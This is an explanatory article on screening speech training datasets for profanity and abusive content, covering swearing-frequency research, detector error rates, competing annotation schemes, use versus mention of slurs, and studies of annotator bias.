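# Screening voice training data for profanity, hate speech and other objectionable content without erasing authentic speech

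## Voice training data, and how much swearing and abuse it contains

Voice training data are recordings of human speech that developers use to build software such as speech recognisers, which turn speech into text; synthetic voices, which turn text into speech; and spoken assistants, which hold conversations. Like any large record of people talking, the recordings contain profanity, or words that most people regard as obscene or vulgar. Some also contain slurs, threats, harassment or sexual talk. The term "objectionable content" covers all of this, and many developers screen for it before they train a model. But swearing and slang are also part of authentic speech, the speech people produce in ordinary life, so a screen that removes abuse can also remove a good deal of normal talk.

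### What a training example contains

A training example usually has three parts: a short audio file, a transcript and a few details about the speaker. Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud, follows this pattern. Each row gives the location of an audio clip, the sentence, a coded identifier for the speaker and, if the speaker chose to supply them, an age band, a gender and an accent. It also counts other volunteers' votes on whether the audio matches the text. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists about 2.57 million clips from 99,724 speakers in the English collection of March 2026. The clips average a little over five seconds each and total 3,766 hours.

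Read speech of this kind is the easiest to control, because someone chooses the words before anyone speaks. About 93 per cent of the sentences in English Common Voice come from Wikipedia. One of Mozilla's sample sentences begins "Pus collects in the renal pelvis", which is correct English but not something people often say in conversation.

In a newer branch of Common Voice for spontaneous speech, volunteers answer questions in their own words (how they treat their neighbours, for instance), and Mozilla asks other volunteers to write down what they hear. The transcripts contain "umm", repeated words and sentences that change direction halfway. This branch is much smaller than the read-speech branch. Mozilla's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026) lists 18 hours of English from 596 speakers, and 69 per cent of the clips still had no transcript. Across all languages, the following release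 added 598 hours of read speech but only 28.7 hours of spontaneous speech, according to Mozilla's *Release live* notice.

Scraped recordings are copied by developers from the internet, where people had posted them for some other purpose. The speech in them varies widely, from audiobooks and lectures to family quarrels. In *Sound Check*, Agnew, Barnett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 175 audio datasets and found that YouTube was the most common source, used in 25 of them. Others drew on podcasts, TED talks, television and parliamentary speeches.

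A developer's choice of source can exclude much of how people really talk before any screening begins. *Monsoon* (2026), a paper on collecting spontaneous speech in 50 languages, points out that a dataset built from existing recordings inherits their speaking style and subject matter, and that current recognisers still do poorly outside read speech. *VietSuperSpeech* (2026), which presents a collection of casual Vietnamese, notes that fillers, false starts and self-corrections are scarce in read speech and audiobooks.

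### What each kind of model learns

Developers train a speech recogniser by feeding it audio, comparing its output with a written transcript, and adjusting the model to reduce the errors. OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours of speech. One person listening day and night would need more than 77 years to hear it all. With that much audio, software has to do most of the screening.

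Text-to-speech models learn the same match in the opposite direction, from text to sound, and their developers care more about clean audio. The *Hi-Fi Multi-Speaker English TTS Dataset* (2021) draws on LibriVox, a library of public-domain books read aloud by volunteers. It includes only readers whose recordings had little background noise, and only clips where a speech recogniser's output matched the book word for word.

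Spoken assistants often combine a language model trained on text with a component that processes sound. Their developers tend to pool many existing datasets. The preprint of *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenASQA, which combines 13 public collections of speech, music and other sound with questions and answers that a language model wrote about them. Anything in those collections carries over into OpenASQA unless somebody removes it.

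Unlike most voice systems, abuse detectors need labelled recordings of abuse, along with harmless recordings for comparison. A recording that the maker of a synthetic voice would throw away may therefore be useful for training a detector. *MuTox* (2024) is a multilingual audio dataset for this purpose. It covers toxicity, a term many studies use for objectionable content, though they define it in different ways.

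### Why developers screen

A voice model might repeat abuse from its training data. Language models can reproduce passages that appeared only a few times in their training data, and Agnew and colleagues infer that large audio models may do the same with small amounts of abuse. They describe a hypothetical voice model that utters slurs unprompted. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence comes from text, and the audit did not test whether any audio model does this.

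The comfort of contributors is another reason, and it matters most in read speech, where volunteers have to say words that someone else chose. *Swearing in informal spoken English* (Love, 2021) describes an experiment in which Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce measured the electrical activity of people's skin, a sign of stress, as they read words aloud. Swear words produced a stronger response than euphemisms such as "f-word", even though the participants were only reading and not insulting anyone. Mozilla has content rules for Common Voice, and volunteers can also report sentences. By March 2026 they had reported 9,638 of the 1.72 million English sentences, just over 0.5 per cent, for reasons that may include spelling mistakes as well as offensive language.

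Children take part too. In the English read-speech collection, 3,237 speakers gave their age as teens, and the true number may well be higher, since 77 per cent of speakers gave no age. Children in scraped data usually haven't volunteered. Agnew and colleagues listened to clips from AudioSet, Google's collection of two million ten-second extracts from YouTube, and found minors talking to the camera in old videos, many with fewer than a thousand views.

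### What swearing is for

Most swearing is not abuse, so developers can't simply remove it all. *Reasons for Swearing as a Form of Self-Talk in Sport and Exercise* distinguishes social swearing, which builds bonds, raises a laugh or marks membership of a group, from annoyance swearing, which releases frustration, pain or stress and often has no audience. Annoyance swearing seems to do some good. *F@#$ pain! A mini-review of the hypoalgesic effects of swearing* describes an experiment in which participants could bear to keep a hand in ice water for longer when they swore.

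Studies of conversation support this. Love and Stenström (2023), in *Corpus-pragmatic perspectives on the contemporary weakening of fuck*, examined how British teenagers used that word in casual talk in the 1990s and the 2010s. Most uses were idiomatic, emphatic or emotional, and potentially abusive ones were infrequent. The study covers only one word and one group of speakers, but that word is the most common swear word in British conversation, and almost any list of forbidden terms would include it.

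### How often people swear

The best counts of swearing come from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large searchable collections of real texts. The Spoken British National Corpus has two collections of informal conversation, one from the early 1990s with about 5 million words and one from the mid-2010s with about 11.4 million. Love searched both for 16 swear words and their variants. He chose words that nearly always refer to something taboo, so he left out "pussy", which can also mean a cat.

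Love found 1,822 swear words per million words in the 1990s conversations (about one in 550) and 1,320 in the 2010s conversations (about one in 760). At twelve words every five seconds, the rate Agnew and colleagues assume for English, an hour of continuous talk would contain about 16 swear words in the earlier corpus and 11 in the later one. The psychologist Timothy Jay, in a review that Love cites, gives a higher range of 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of all words, probably partly because other researchers used longer lists of swear words. A study of Irish English that used a list of 22 words found 0.16 per cent, close to Love's figures.

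Most swearing uses only a few words. "Fuck", "shit" and "bloody", with their variants, make up three quarters of the swearing that Love counted in the 2010s. Jay reports in *The Utility and Ubiquity of Taboo Words* that ten words account for 80 per cent of swearing in public.

Swearing rates vary widely between speakers. Swearing rises through adolescence, peaks in the twenties and then declines. In a socially balanced part of the 2010s corpus, men used about 18 swear words per ten thousand words and women about 11. Students used 25, while working-class and middle-class speakers both used just under 12. In the 1990s data, working-class speakers used 41 and middle-class speakers 8, though Love suspects that a small number of prolific swearers may have raised the working-class figure. A dataset recorded mainly from students will contain more swearing than one recorded from pensioners, whatever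 its rules.

Whether people know they are being recorded also matters. Most speakers in the 1990s corpus did not know, whereas those in the 2010s corpus had consented beforehand. Love thinks this may explain the fall in swearing better than any change in British manners. The evidence is thin (one contributor to the later corpus remarked on how quickly people seemed to forget the recording), but if he is right, volunteers who knowingly record themselves for a voice dataset will also swear less than they do at home.

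Love counted words regardless of the speaker's intention, so all these rates include jokes and insults alike. His list also has no racial slurs, so his results can't be used to estimate how often people use slurs, let alone how often they threaten or harass one another.

Clip length also affects how much data a developer loses by discarding every recording that contains a swear word. A collection of five-second clips would lose perhaps one or two in a hundred at the 2010s rate. A ten-minute conversation contains nearly two swear words on average, so the same rule could remove a large part of a conversational dataset.

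### Precision, recall and false positives

Anyone who runs a detector over speech needs to know how often it flags harmless recordings and how often it misses abusive ones. Suppose a collection has 1,000 recordings, 20 of which contain real abuse. A detector flags 50, of which 15 are abusive and 35 are harmless, and misses the other 5 abusive recordings.

- Precision is the share of flagged recordings that deserve the flag: 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent.
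- Recall is the share of abusive recordings that the detector finds: 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable recordings that the detector wrongly flags: 35 out of 980, or about 3.6 per cent.

Most of the flagged recordings are harmless, even though the false positive rate is only 3.6 per cent. Harmless recordings outnumber abusive ones by 49 to 1, so the harmless recordings flagged by mistake outnumber all the abusive ones.

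The share of a dataset that a detector flags can therefore differ from the share that is abusive. The flagged share equals recall times the abusive share, plus the false positive rate times the acceptable share. In the example, that is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.036 × 0.98, or about 5 per cent, although only 2 per cent of the dataset is abusive. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would flag 1 per cent of a collection that contained no abuse.

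### The Sound Check audit

*Sound Check* is the broadest measurement of objectionable content in audio datasets. Agnew and colleagues listed the 175 datasets used for training or testing in 149 papers on audio models from the year to May 2024. They then took the largest and most used datasets for speech, music and other sounds, dropped any that were unavailable, duplicate or unsuitable, and audited the remaining nine. These included Common Voice, LibriVox, AudioSet, three music collections, and GigaSpeech, which mixes audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube.

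The audit used transcripts, which the team made with Whisper where a dataset lacked good ones. For AudioSet, they transcribed a random sample of more than 50,000 clips. They searched the transcripts for terms from a published profanity list and separately ran pysentimento, a text classifier that uses swear words and other cues in the wording. The classifier flagged roughly 1 to 3 per cent of each dataset's content as toxic, which amounts to hundreds of hours in collections this large.

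These percentages look close to what Love's counts suggest. At twelve words per sentence, his 2010s rate means that at most 1.6 per cent of sentences contain a swear word. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the classifier was not counting swear words and none of the nine datasets consists of private conversation.

All the datasets contained some profane words, but LibriVox, GigaSpeech and the Free Music Archive had by far the most, with many thousands of racist and anti-gay terms. LibriVox consists of volunteers reading published books that are out of copyright and often more than a century old, and Agnew and colleagues suggest that the slurs came from these books. A volunteer who reads a bigoted character's lines isn't insulting anyone, but the recording still contains the slur. Of the 59 speech papers in the survey, 35 referred to LibriVox or to a dataset derived from it. A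 developer who chooses audiobooks over podcasts to avoid slurs may end up with more of them.

Agnew and colleagues warn that "profanity is not the same as toxicity" and that in some contexts the words on their list are neither. In the preprint, they add that such tools are more likely to mistakenly flag material relating to Black or LGBTQ+ people, and they present their figures as signs of broad trends that need closer study.

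The preprint's own examples support this. It prints ten transcripts, chosen at random from the AudioSet clips that the classifier had flagged as hateful. Four contain no swear word, including the fragment "do this without killing us", "You're despicable", and what seems to be commentary on a wrestling match. The other six include a complaint about someone being a pain and a few lines of a song about drinking. Hardly any of the ten attack anyone as a member of a group, which is what hate speech ordinarily means, though ten clips are too few to estimate the classifier's precision. A separate search of the AudioSet transcripts for "gay" and its plural found only 26 clips, and in several of those the speaker used the word as an insult.

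## How the categories of objectionable speech are defined

Screening recordings for objectionable content requires a written definition of what counts. Without one, two annotators, the people who listen to clips and label them, may well label the same clip differently. Definitions differ a good deal between datasets. Some datasets treat a sarcastic compliment as toxic, while others have no category for it. A swear word shouted at nobody can be labeled toxic or harmless, depending on the guidelines.

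### The MuTox guidelines

*MuTox*, from researchers at Meta, includes the instructions given to its annotators, who labelled 20,000 clips in English, 20,000 in Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. Each clip holds one utterance, roughly the spoken equivalent of a sentence. The English and Spanish clips last two to eight seconds, because annotators struggled to understand shorter clips and longer ones could give them too much to judge at once.

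The guidelines treat four kinds of language as toxic:

- Profanities are slurs and language that people regard as obscene, repulsive, excessively vulgar or scatological. The examples include "shit", "asshole" and "fucking".
- Hate speech demeans, disparages, belittles or insults groups of people, as in "men are trash".
- Pornographic language refers to sexual acts, or refers in a vulgar way to parts of the body that people associate with sex.
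- Physical violence or bullying language bullies, threatens or silences individuals, as in "shut the fuck up".

Annotators had to leave three other kinds unlabelled:

- Common innocuous slang is colloquial but inoffensive, such as "cops" for police officers.
- Appearance of hate covers hatred of things other than people, as in "I hate this movie!"
- Appearance of obscenity covers language that sounds like profanity or pornographic language but has no human target, as in "school sucks!"

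The researchers say they chose the toxic cases "arbitrarily", because toxicity depends so much on the experience of the person receiving it. A toxic label in *MuTox* means that an annotator thought the clip fitted this list, not that the words hurt anyone.

The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Slurs count as profanity, although they usually attack a group, and "retard", which many people consider a slur, appears as an example of bullying.

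Annotators who heard toxicity then indicated whether it came from specific words, which they had to write down, or from a "perlocutionary" effect. This term from the philosophy of language means the effect an utterance has on the listener. The guidelines give the example "it would be a shame if something happened to your family". The literal meaning is that something bad could happen, the speaker's act is a thinly veiled threat, and the perlocutionary effect is the listener's fear.

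Annotators could choose from three such effects: an aggressive raising of the voice, an aggressive tone, or a threat, veiled or not. The first two describe the speaker's delivery, while a veiled threat needs no special delivery. The question therefore doesn't cleanly separate words from sound, but it helps a developer find clips whose harm a list of swear words would miss.

### Four other schemes

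Amazon Transcribe, a speech recognition service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an optional toxicity detector for voice chat in games and social apps. AWS's *Detecting toxic speech* defines seven categories. One of them, "graphic" speech, meaning unpleasantly vivid description, has no counterpart in *MuTox*. The detector gives each stretch of speech between pauses a score from 0 to 1 for every category. In its description of the detector's uses and limits, AWS (2023) notes that the categories overlap, so the same words can count as profanity, an insult and hate speech.

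*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToxiAlert-Bench, a collection of 32,561 English clips. The researchers started with sarcasm, horror and sexual content as fixed categories. An annotator wrote a short description of every other harmful clip, software grouped similar descriptions, and an annotator corrected the groups. This produced twenty labels under seven main headings. The advantage of this method is that the labels reflect what the recordings contain, but several, such as "Death", "Drugs" and "Political Sensitivity", name a topic instead of a kind of harm.

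They also recorded whether the toxicity was in the words, the delivery or both. In 6,728 clips it was only in the delivery. For many of these, the researchers had a language model write sentences without offensive words, then used synthetic voices to make them sound sarcastic, frightening or sexual.

*ToxicTone*, a Mandarin dataset published in 2025 by Luo, Lin and colleagues, goes further in separating the form of toxicity from its source. The form is the kind of harmful speech, such as profanity or bullying. The source is what makes it harmful, either specific words or one of four tones of voice. For example, "You are so smart, you are a genius" contains no offensive words, but it can be sarcasm in form with a sarcastic tone as its source.

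An older scheme comes from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots that talked with the public. Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Conversational AI*, wanted to screen both the chatbots' replies and the internet conversations used to train them. Their report lists five classes in one place and adds a sixth, insults, in another. The classes apply to text because the chatbots produced their replies as text before Amazon's software spoke them.

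| Scheme | Categories | Words or delivery | Several categories for one clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MuTox* | Profanities; hate speech; pornographic language; physical violence or bullying | A separate question asks whether words or effects cause the toxicity | No rule |
| Amazon Transcribe, from AWS | Profanity; hate speech; sexual; insults; violence or threat; graphic; harassment or abuse | One score per category combines both | Yes |
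| ToxiAlert-Bench, from Ba and colleagues | Sarcasm; horror; sexual content; mental health and risk (self-harm and suicide, extremism, drugs); ideology (historical, social, political and religious sensitivity); violence and harm (violence, illegal acts, personal abuse, threats, death, child safety, vulgar language); discrimination (gender, racial, other) | Words, delivery or both | No |
| ToxicTone, from Luo and colleagues | Profanities; hate speech; pornographic language; bullying; sarcasm; other | Specific words; angry or violent tone; dismissive or impatient tone; sarcastic tone; threatening tone | Yes |
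| Alexa Prize, from Ram and colleagues | Profanity; sexual; racially offensive; hate speech; insulting; violent | Words only | Yes |

Categories with the same name can cover different speech. ToxicTone gives "idiot" as an example of profanity, whereas MuTox puts comparable insults under bullying. A developer therefore can't compare the amount of profanity in two datasets without reading both definitions.

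### An exclamation that insults nobody

In January 2026, a Common Voice contributor asked in the forum thread *CVSS. Is offensive lexicon strictly forbidden* whether "offensive" meant only insults to people and groups, or whether volunteers should also report an answer like "Fuck! I forgot the right word!" The example is a good test because the speaker is swearing out of ordinary annoyance and insults no one.

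The answer is unclear under *MuTox*. "Fucking" is on its list of profanities, and its definition of profanity doesn't require a target. But the exclusion for apparent obscenity covers language that isn't directed at people, such as this exclamation. Perhaps the exclusion is only for words that resemble profanity, such as "sucks", and real swear words always count. That reading fits the text better, and *MuTox* probably encouraged it by pointing annotators to a published list of toxic words, but two careful annotators could still easily disagree.

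Amazon's definition of profanity requires only impolite, vulgar or offensive words, so a swear word used as an exclamation should score high for profanity and low for everything else. A developer can then ignore the profanity score and act only on threats or hate speech. The service also gives an overall toxicity score, but anyone who relies on it loses this distinction.

AWS suggests that customers who want to permit "friendly banter" can adjust the threshold, the score above which the software flags a clip. However, the scores measure the detector's confidence, not how bad the speech is, and "fuck" can score high simply because it is clearly a profanity. AWS also recommends higher thresholds for a more inclusive environment, which appears to be a mistake, because a higher threshold lets more speech through.

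The closest label to profanity in ToxiAlert-Bench is "Vulgar Language", which Ba and colleagues placed under "Violence & Harm", alongside threats and child safety, where it accounts for 467 of 4,630 clips. A developer who removed that whole category would lose profane exclamations along with the threats.

ToxicTone describes profanities as offensive words that show "disrespect or negativity". Frustration is negative, so a Mandarin swear word said in frustration would probably count. The source of the toxicity would be the specific words, and perhaps an angry tone as well. The Alexa Prize report lists profanity as a class without defining it further, and the swear word alone would presumably be enough to place speech in that class.

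Most of these schemes make it hard to record that a clip contains a swear word but is harmless. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,396 half-minute segments of Punjabi songs, shows the problem most clearly. Annotators decided whether each segment was toxic, and if it wasn't, they had to set every category to zero, including profanity. An annotator who heard a swear word in an affectionate song had to either call the segment toxic or leave the word unrecorded. This would not happen if annotators were asked separately whether the clip contains a swear word and whether the speaker attacks anyone.

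### Words, intentions and targets

The philosopher Rebecca Roache thinks that the words themselves don't make swearing offensive, according to her interviewer on *The Ethics of Swearing* (2025), an episode of the podcast Examining Ethics. If she is right, developers can't use categories based on vocabulary to determine which recordings are offensive.

Vocabulary is much easier to recognise than intention. Ram and colleagues' text classifiers caught 90 per cent of profane responses but only 40 per cent of insulting ones, with accuracy above 90 per cent for both. Those classifiers are old and used only text, but people also find profanity easier to identify. Kaur and colleagues' annotators agreed about it more than about any other category. Word-based categories probably survive because they can be applied consistently, even where the speaker's intention matters more than the words.

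Definitions also differ over who the target must be. *MuTox* defines hate speech as aimed at groups and bullying as aimed at individuals. Amazon's hate speech category also covers attacks on a single person if they are based on race, religion, gender or another identity. It includes speech that "criticizes" people on that basis, which is a much lower threshold than dehumanising them. Calmly objecting to a religious group's customs could therefore count as hate speech.

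### A polite threat

A swear-word list would not catch "It would be a shame if something happened to your family", but most of the schemes have a category that fits it. *MuTox* classes it as bullying language, with a veiled threat as the perlocutionary effect. Amazon has a category for violence or threat, and ToxiAlert-Bench has a "Threats" label. ToxicTone would treat it as bullying with a threatening tone, and the Alexa Prize's violent class includes threatening responses.

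Annotators may not use a category even when one exists. The threat depends on what the speaker and listener know about each other, which a clip of a few seconds seldom reveals. A worried neighbour could say almost the same sentence and mean it kindly.

Another gap in Ba and colleagues' scheme is that only sarcasm, horror and sexual content can be toxic through delivery alone, because they found no consistent pattern of this in other categories. All 208 clips labelled as threats therefore contain threatening words. The scheme could not class "See you tomorrow", spoken with menace, as a threat, though an annotator might file it under horror.

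### A slur read from a book

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", whereas "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. They focus on two kinds of mention: repeating someone else's language and commenting on a word as a word. An audiobook volunteer who reads out a bigoted character's slur from an old novel is doing something close to the first.

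In formal writing, quotation marks often signal that a word is being mentioned rather than used, though people tend to leave them out online. Speech has no quotation marks, so an audiobook narrator may change voice for a character or go on to read "said the sheriff". Cutting the recording into five-second clips can separate a slur from the words that show who is speaking.

None of the five schemes has an explicit exception for mention. *MuTox* counts a slur as profanity whoever says it, although its definition of hate speech, as language used to demean a group, might not cover a narrator. ToxiAlert-Bench clearly includes narration. Ba and colleagues illustrate their annotation format with a clip from LibriSpeech, a dataset made from LibriVox audiobooks. Its label is racial discrimination, its source is the text alone, and its description reads "Racial Discrimination, Slavery". A recording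 of someone reading an abolitionist's memoir might well get the same label.

To find real examples of toxicity, Ba and colleagues labelled nearly 297,000 clips from existing speech datasets. They marked 6.5 per cent of the LibriSpeech clips as toxic, against 1.7 per cent of those from Common Voice. LibriSpeech speakers read classic novels, while Common Voice speakers read mostly from Wikipedia. The difference probably arises because novels contain more violence, death and prejudice, and the scheme labels a sentence by its subject, regardless of why anyone says it.

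Experiments on text show why the distinction between using and mentioning objectionable language matters for screening. Gligorić and colleagues tested language models on counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims and often repeat them to do so. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, mistook mention for use in 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech. Across replies to hateful and false claims together, it wrongly classed 16 per cent as harmful when it had failed to make the distinction, and 5 per cent when it had made it correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors. Newer models may make fewer errors, but audio may be harder to classify than text.

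### Who is speaking

Reclaimed slurs pose a different problem, because the speaker is actually using the slur and the words can be the same as in a hateful use. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs in online posts, distinguishes two kinds of reclamation in its annotation instructions. In pride reclamation, a member of the group uses the slur to express pride in belonging. In insular reclamation, members use it as a sign of camaraderie while presenting it as an unacceptable way to refer to the group. Counterspeech and discussion of the slur itself have separate labels.

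These definitions are careful, but they depend on knowing who is speaking. The annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group before deciding which kind of reclamation a post contained. In a recording, the voice may offer clues to the speaker's ethnicity or sexuality, but it doesn't reliably reveal either.

Careful definitions may not help software much either. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 of these posts, adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Gligorić and colleagues found that explanations did reduce errors, but the tasks differ. When a sentence only mentions objectionable speech, it usually contains some sign of it, such as "the claim that", whereas the evidence for reclamation may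 lie entirely outside the sentence.

### Severity and doubt

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish one swear word from a detailed threat. Kaur and colleagues added a severity scale, on which a single profanity is mild, sustained objectification or a general threat is moderate, and explicit violence, a named target or incitement is severe. Of 705 toxic segments, 112 were mild, 357 moderate and 236 severe. With labels like these, a developer could keep the mild segments and remove the rest. None of the five schemes in the table has such a scale.

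Some datasets also let annotators say they don't know. In the *MuTox* results, 547 English clips (2.7 per cent) and 391 Spanish clips fall into a "cannot say" group. *TTA-Bench* (2025), a test of models that generate sound from written descriptions, offers the labels "Toxic", "Non-toxic" and "Uncertain". Kaur and colleagues' annotators had to choose a label but could also flag the segment as uncertain.

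Without such an option, somebody has to decide whether each doubtful clip gets the same label as the clearly objectionable clips or the clearly acceptable ones. Kaur and colleagues labelled a segment toxic when their four annotators split evenly. That rule is reasonable for collecting examples of toxicity, but a developer who used it to filter training data would remove recordings that half the annotators found acceptable.

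### Broad or narrow categories

Annotators can learn a single broad category quickly, and they needn't argue about whether an insult is also hate speech. If the developer is going to delete every toxic clip, the exact type makes no difference. Broad definitions also catch more of the objectionable speech. That is a strong reason to use one when training a talking toy, where one slur could do more damage than the loss of a few thousand harmless clips.

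But broad categories can include many ordinary sounds and kinds of speech. *TTA-Bench*'s guidance for raters lists crying, whispering, emotional laughter, "ambiguous breathing" and running sounds among possible signs of toxicity. ToxiAlert-Bench contains 2,824 clips labelled as sarcasm and 537 labelled as politically sensitive. These labels may suit the research they were made for, but a developer who deleted everything with these labels would lose jokes, ghost stories and political arguments, and a synthetic voice trained on the remaining speech might sound flat.

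Narrow categories can protect such speech by listing exceptions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial text moderation, sorts wrongly flagged comments into types that could serve as exceptions, including counterspeech, slurs and profanity without hate, dialect that the software misreads, and neutral references to marginalised groups. Adding exceptions makes guidelines longer, requires more judgment calls and leads to more missed abuse. Ram and colleagues found the same trade-off with keyword lists, as a broad list flagged too much harmless text and a carefully chosen one missed too much offensive text. Narrow categories can also leave too few examples for training a detector. ToxicTone, for example, has nearly 5,800 clips of bullying but fewer than 400 of pornographic language.

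On balance, the case for narrow labels is stronger, because developers can always merge them later. A developer who wants a very cautious filter can remove every clip with any label, while another can keep swearing and remove only threats. If a dataset is marked only "toxic" or "safe", they would have to listen to it all again to make that choice. Narrow labels still have to make useful distinctions. ToxiAlert-Bench has twenty labels, but they can't separate a slur read by a narrator from one shouted at a stranger. Asking whether the speaker is using the slur or only mentioning it could separate the two.

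## Who sets the rules and labels the recordings

Once a developer has defined objectionable content, people still have to apply the definition. Annotators, who listen to the recordings and label them, usually decide, though they may know less than anyone else involved because they hear a stranger for a few seconds. The developer, the speaker and the speaker's community could also have a say. The developer knows what the data are for, the community knows how its members use their own words, and only the speaker knows the intention behind a remark.

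The guidelines determine how much freedom annotators have. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, follows Röttger and colleagues in distinguishing prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators are meant to apply a single interpretation, so a disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, they use their own judgement, so a disagreement is part of the result. More than half of the datasets in the survey, 78 in all, give no demographic information about their annotators. If such a dataset used descriptive guidelines, nobody can tell whose judgement its labels record.

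### A second labelling of MuTox

In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2025) describe the labelling of speech in unusual detail. They needed careful labels to test whether detectors wrongly flag clips that mention groups such as women or Muslims, so they relabelled the 1,954 English and Spanish clips in the *MuTox* test set, using the *MuTox* definition of toxicity.

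Three annotators worked on each language, all of them contributors to the paper. The English group had two speakers of American English and one of British English, and the Spanish group had speakers of Cuban, European and Rioplatense Spanish (the variety of the River Plate region). After a trial on 20 other clips, they worked in three stages:

1. Each annotator listened alone to about 950 clips, spending 30 to 45 seconds on each, and answered the question "Does the audio contain toxicity?" with yes, no or "cannot say". The last answer was for clips that were unclear, cut off or dependent on context. The annotators also noted any groups that the speaker mentioned. Only then did they see the software's transcript, which needed correcting for 21 per cent of the clips.
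2. The team worked out the majority answer for each clip. Each annotator reviewed these answers alone and flagged any that seemed wrong.
3. The annotators for each language met to discuss the flagged clips, along with any that had received three different answers. Whoever had flagged a clip explained why, and the group tried to agree.

After the first stage, all three annotators agreed about toxicity in 66 per cent of clips. Two agreed in another 32 per cent, and all three gave different answers in the remaining 2 per cent. All three agreed on the transcript for about 85 per cent of clips, but they never settled the wording of seven clips.

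Only 7 per cent of the clips went to discussion over toxicity, so in roughly four-fifths of the clips that had divided the annotators, the outvoted annotator let the majority answer stand. Some had presumably made a mistake or changed their minds, while others may not have thought the clip worth arguing about.

At the end, 40 clips had the label "cannot say", meaning the annotators agreed that the clip did not contain enough information, and 8 had "no consensus", meaning they still disagreed. Together these clips made up 2.5 per cent of the total.

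The small final figure understates how hard the task was. These annotators were colleagues who met often and could refine the guidelines as they went. They agreed, for instance, that describing violence, as a news report does, should not count as violent language. Paid annotators who label each clip once and never meet cannot resolve their differences this way.

### Reclaimed words and missing context

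Bell and colleagues told the annotators not to infer who was speaking. Guessing someone's race from their voice can bring errors and stereotypes into the labels, but whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who says it. In one clip, the speaker calls a man "your below average" followed by a form of the n-word that is common in African American English. The annotators could not tell whether the word was an insult, so they chose "cannot say", as they typically did for reclaimed words.

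Bell and colleagues acknowledge that this may skew the labels for certain dialects. A developer who discards every "cannot say" clip will lose reclaimed words that nobody has judged objectionable, along with mumbling and background noise. The annotators' own backgrounds may also have mattered, since they described themselves as White, Hispanic or Middle Eastern, and none identified as Black. A Black annotator might have recognised the usage even without knowing who the speaker was.

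The *MuTox* clips also leave out a lot of context because they are short. "We are gonna have a talk, you and me. You fuckers" could be a joke between friends or the start of a fight, and the annotators' final label for this clip was also "cannot say". In another clip, someone says that a gay person has to stop being gay to be right with God. The annotators were unsure whether the speaker believed this or was describing what other people say, and they eventually labelled it toxic.

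Many of the clips came from sermons and Bible readings. In one Spanish clip, the speaker promises to kill an opponent and make his people servants, in words close to Goliath's challenge to the Israelites. The annotators reached no consensus on it. They gave the label "toxic" to another Bible passage, a demand that the wicked men of Gibeah be handed over to die. A few more seconds of audio might have included the name of the book or the start of the sermon.

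Bell and colleagues recommend longer clips and suggest that annotators rely mainly on the audio, since many doubtful cases became clearer when the group listened again. They also advise against leaving the labelling to language models, though they did not test a model as an annotator and models have improved since. Even a much better model could not recover a sentence that a five-second clip leaves out.

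### What annotators know and believe

In earlier experiments on text, researchers did the opposite and told annotators about the writer. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and the researchers encouraged a third to consider the writer's likely race.

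Workers who were neither told the dialect nor prompted to think about race said that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 per cent of their answers. The figure was 33.1 per cent for workers who were told the dialect, which software had guessed, and 30.1 per cent for those prompted to think about race. Three-quarters of the workers were white, so some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The effect could also be smaller in speech, where annotators can often hear the dialect for themselves.

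Ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

Attitudes had much less influence on ratings of posts in African American English. Annotators with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts.

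The study also covered harmless swearing, such as "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt". People who were more traditional tended to find these posts more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. A developer whose annotators are mostly traditional can therefore expect somewhat more objections to harmless swearing.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) studied raters' identity directly in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* They recruited three pools of American raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool rated the same 25,500 news comments, with five ratings per comment.

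The differences were small. The LGBTQ pool was slightly more likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic, while the African American pool showed no significant difference. African American raters were a little less likely to see an insult but more likely to see a threat.

Who did the rating hardly affected the profanity scores. The average scores of the African American and control pools differed by a point or more on fewer than 1 per cent of comments for profanity and 12.4 per cent for toxicity, although the toxicity scale was also longer. Of the comments with large differences on toxicity, 71 per cent mentioned one of the groups, against about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. A developer looking only for swear words therefore has less reason to worry about who the annotators are than one looking for hate speech.

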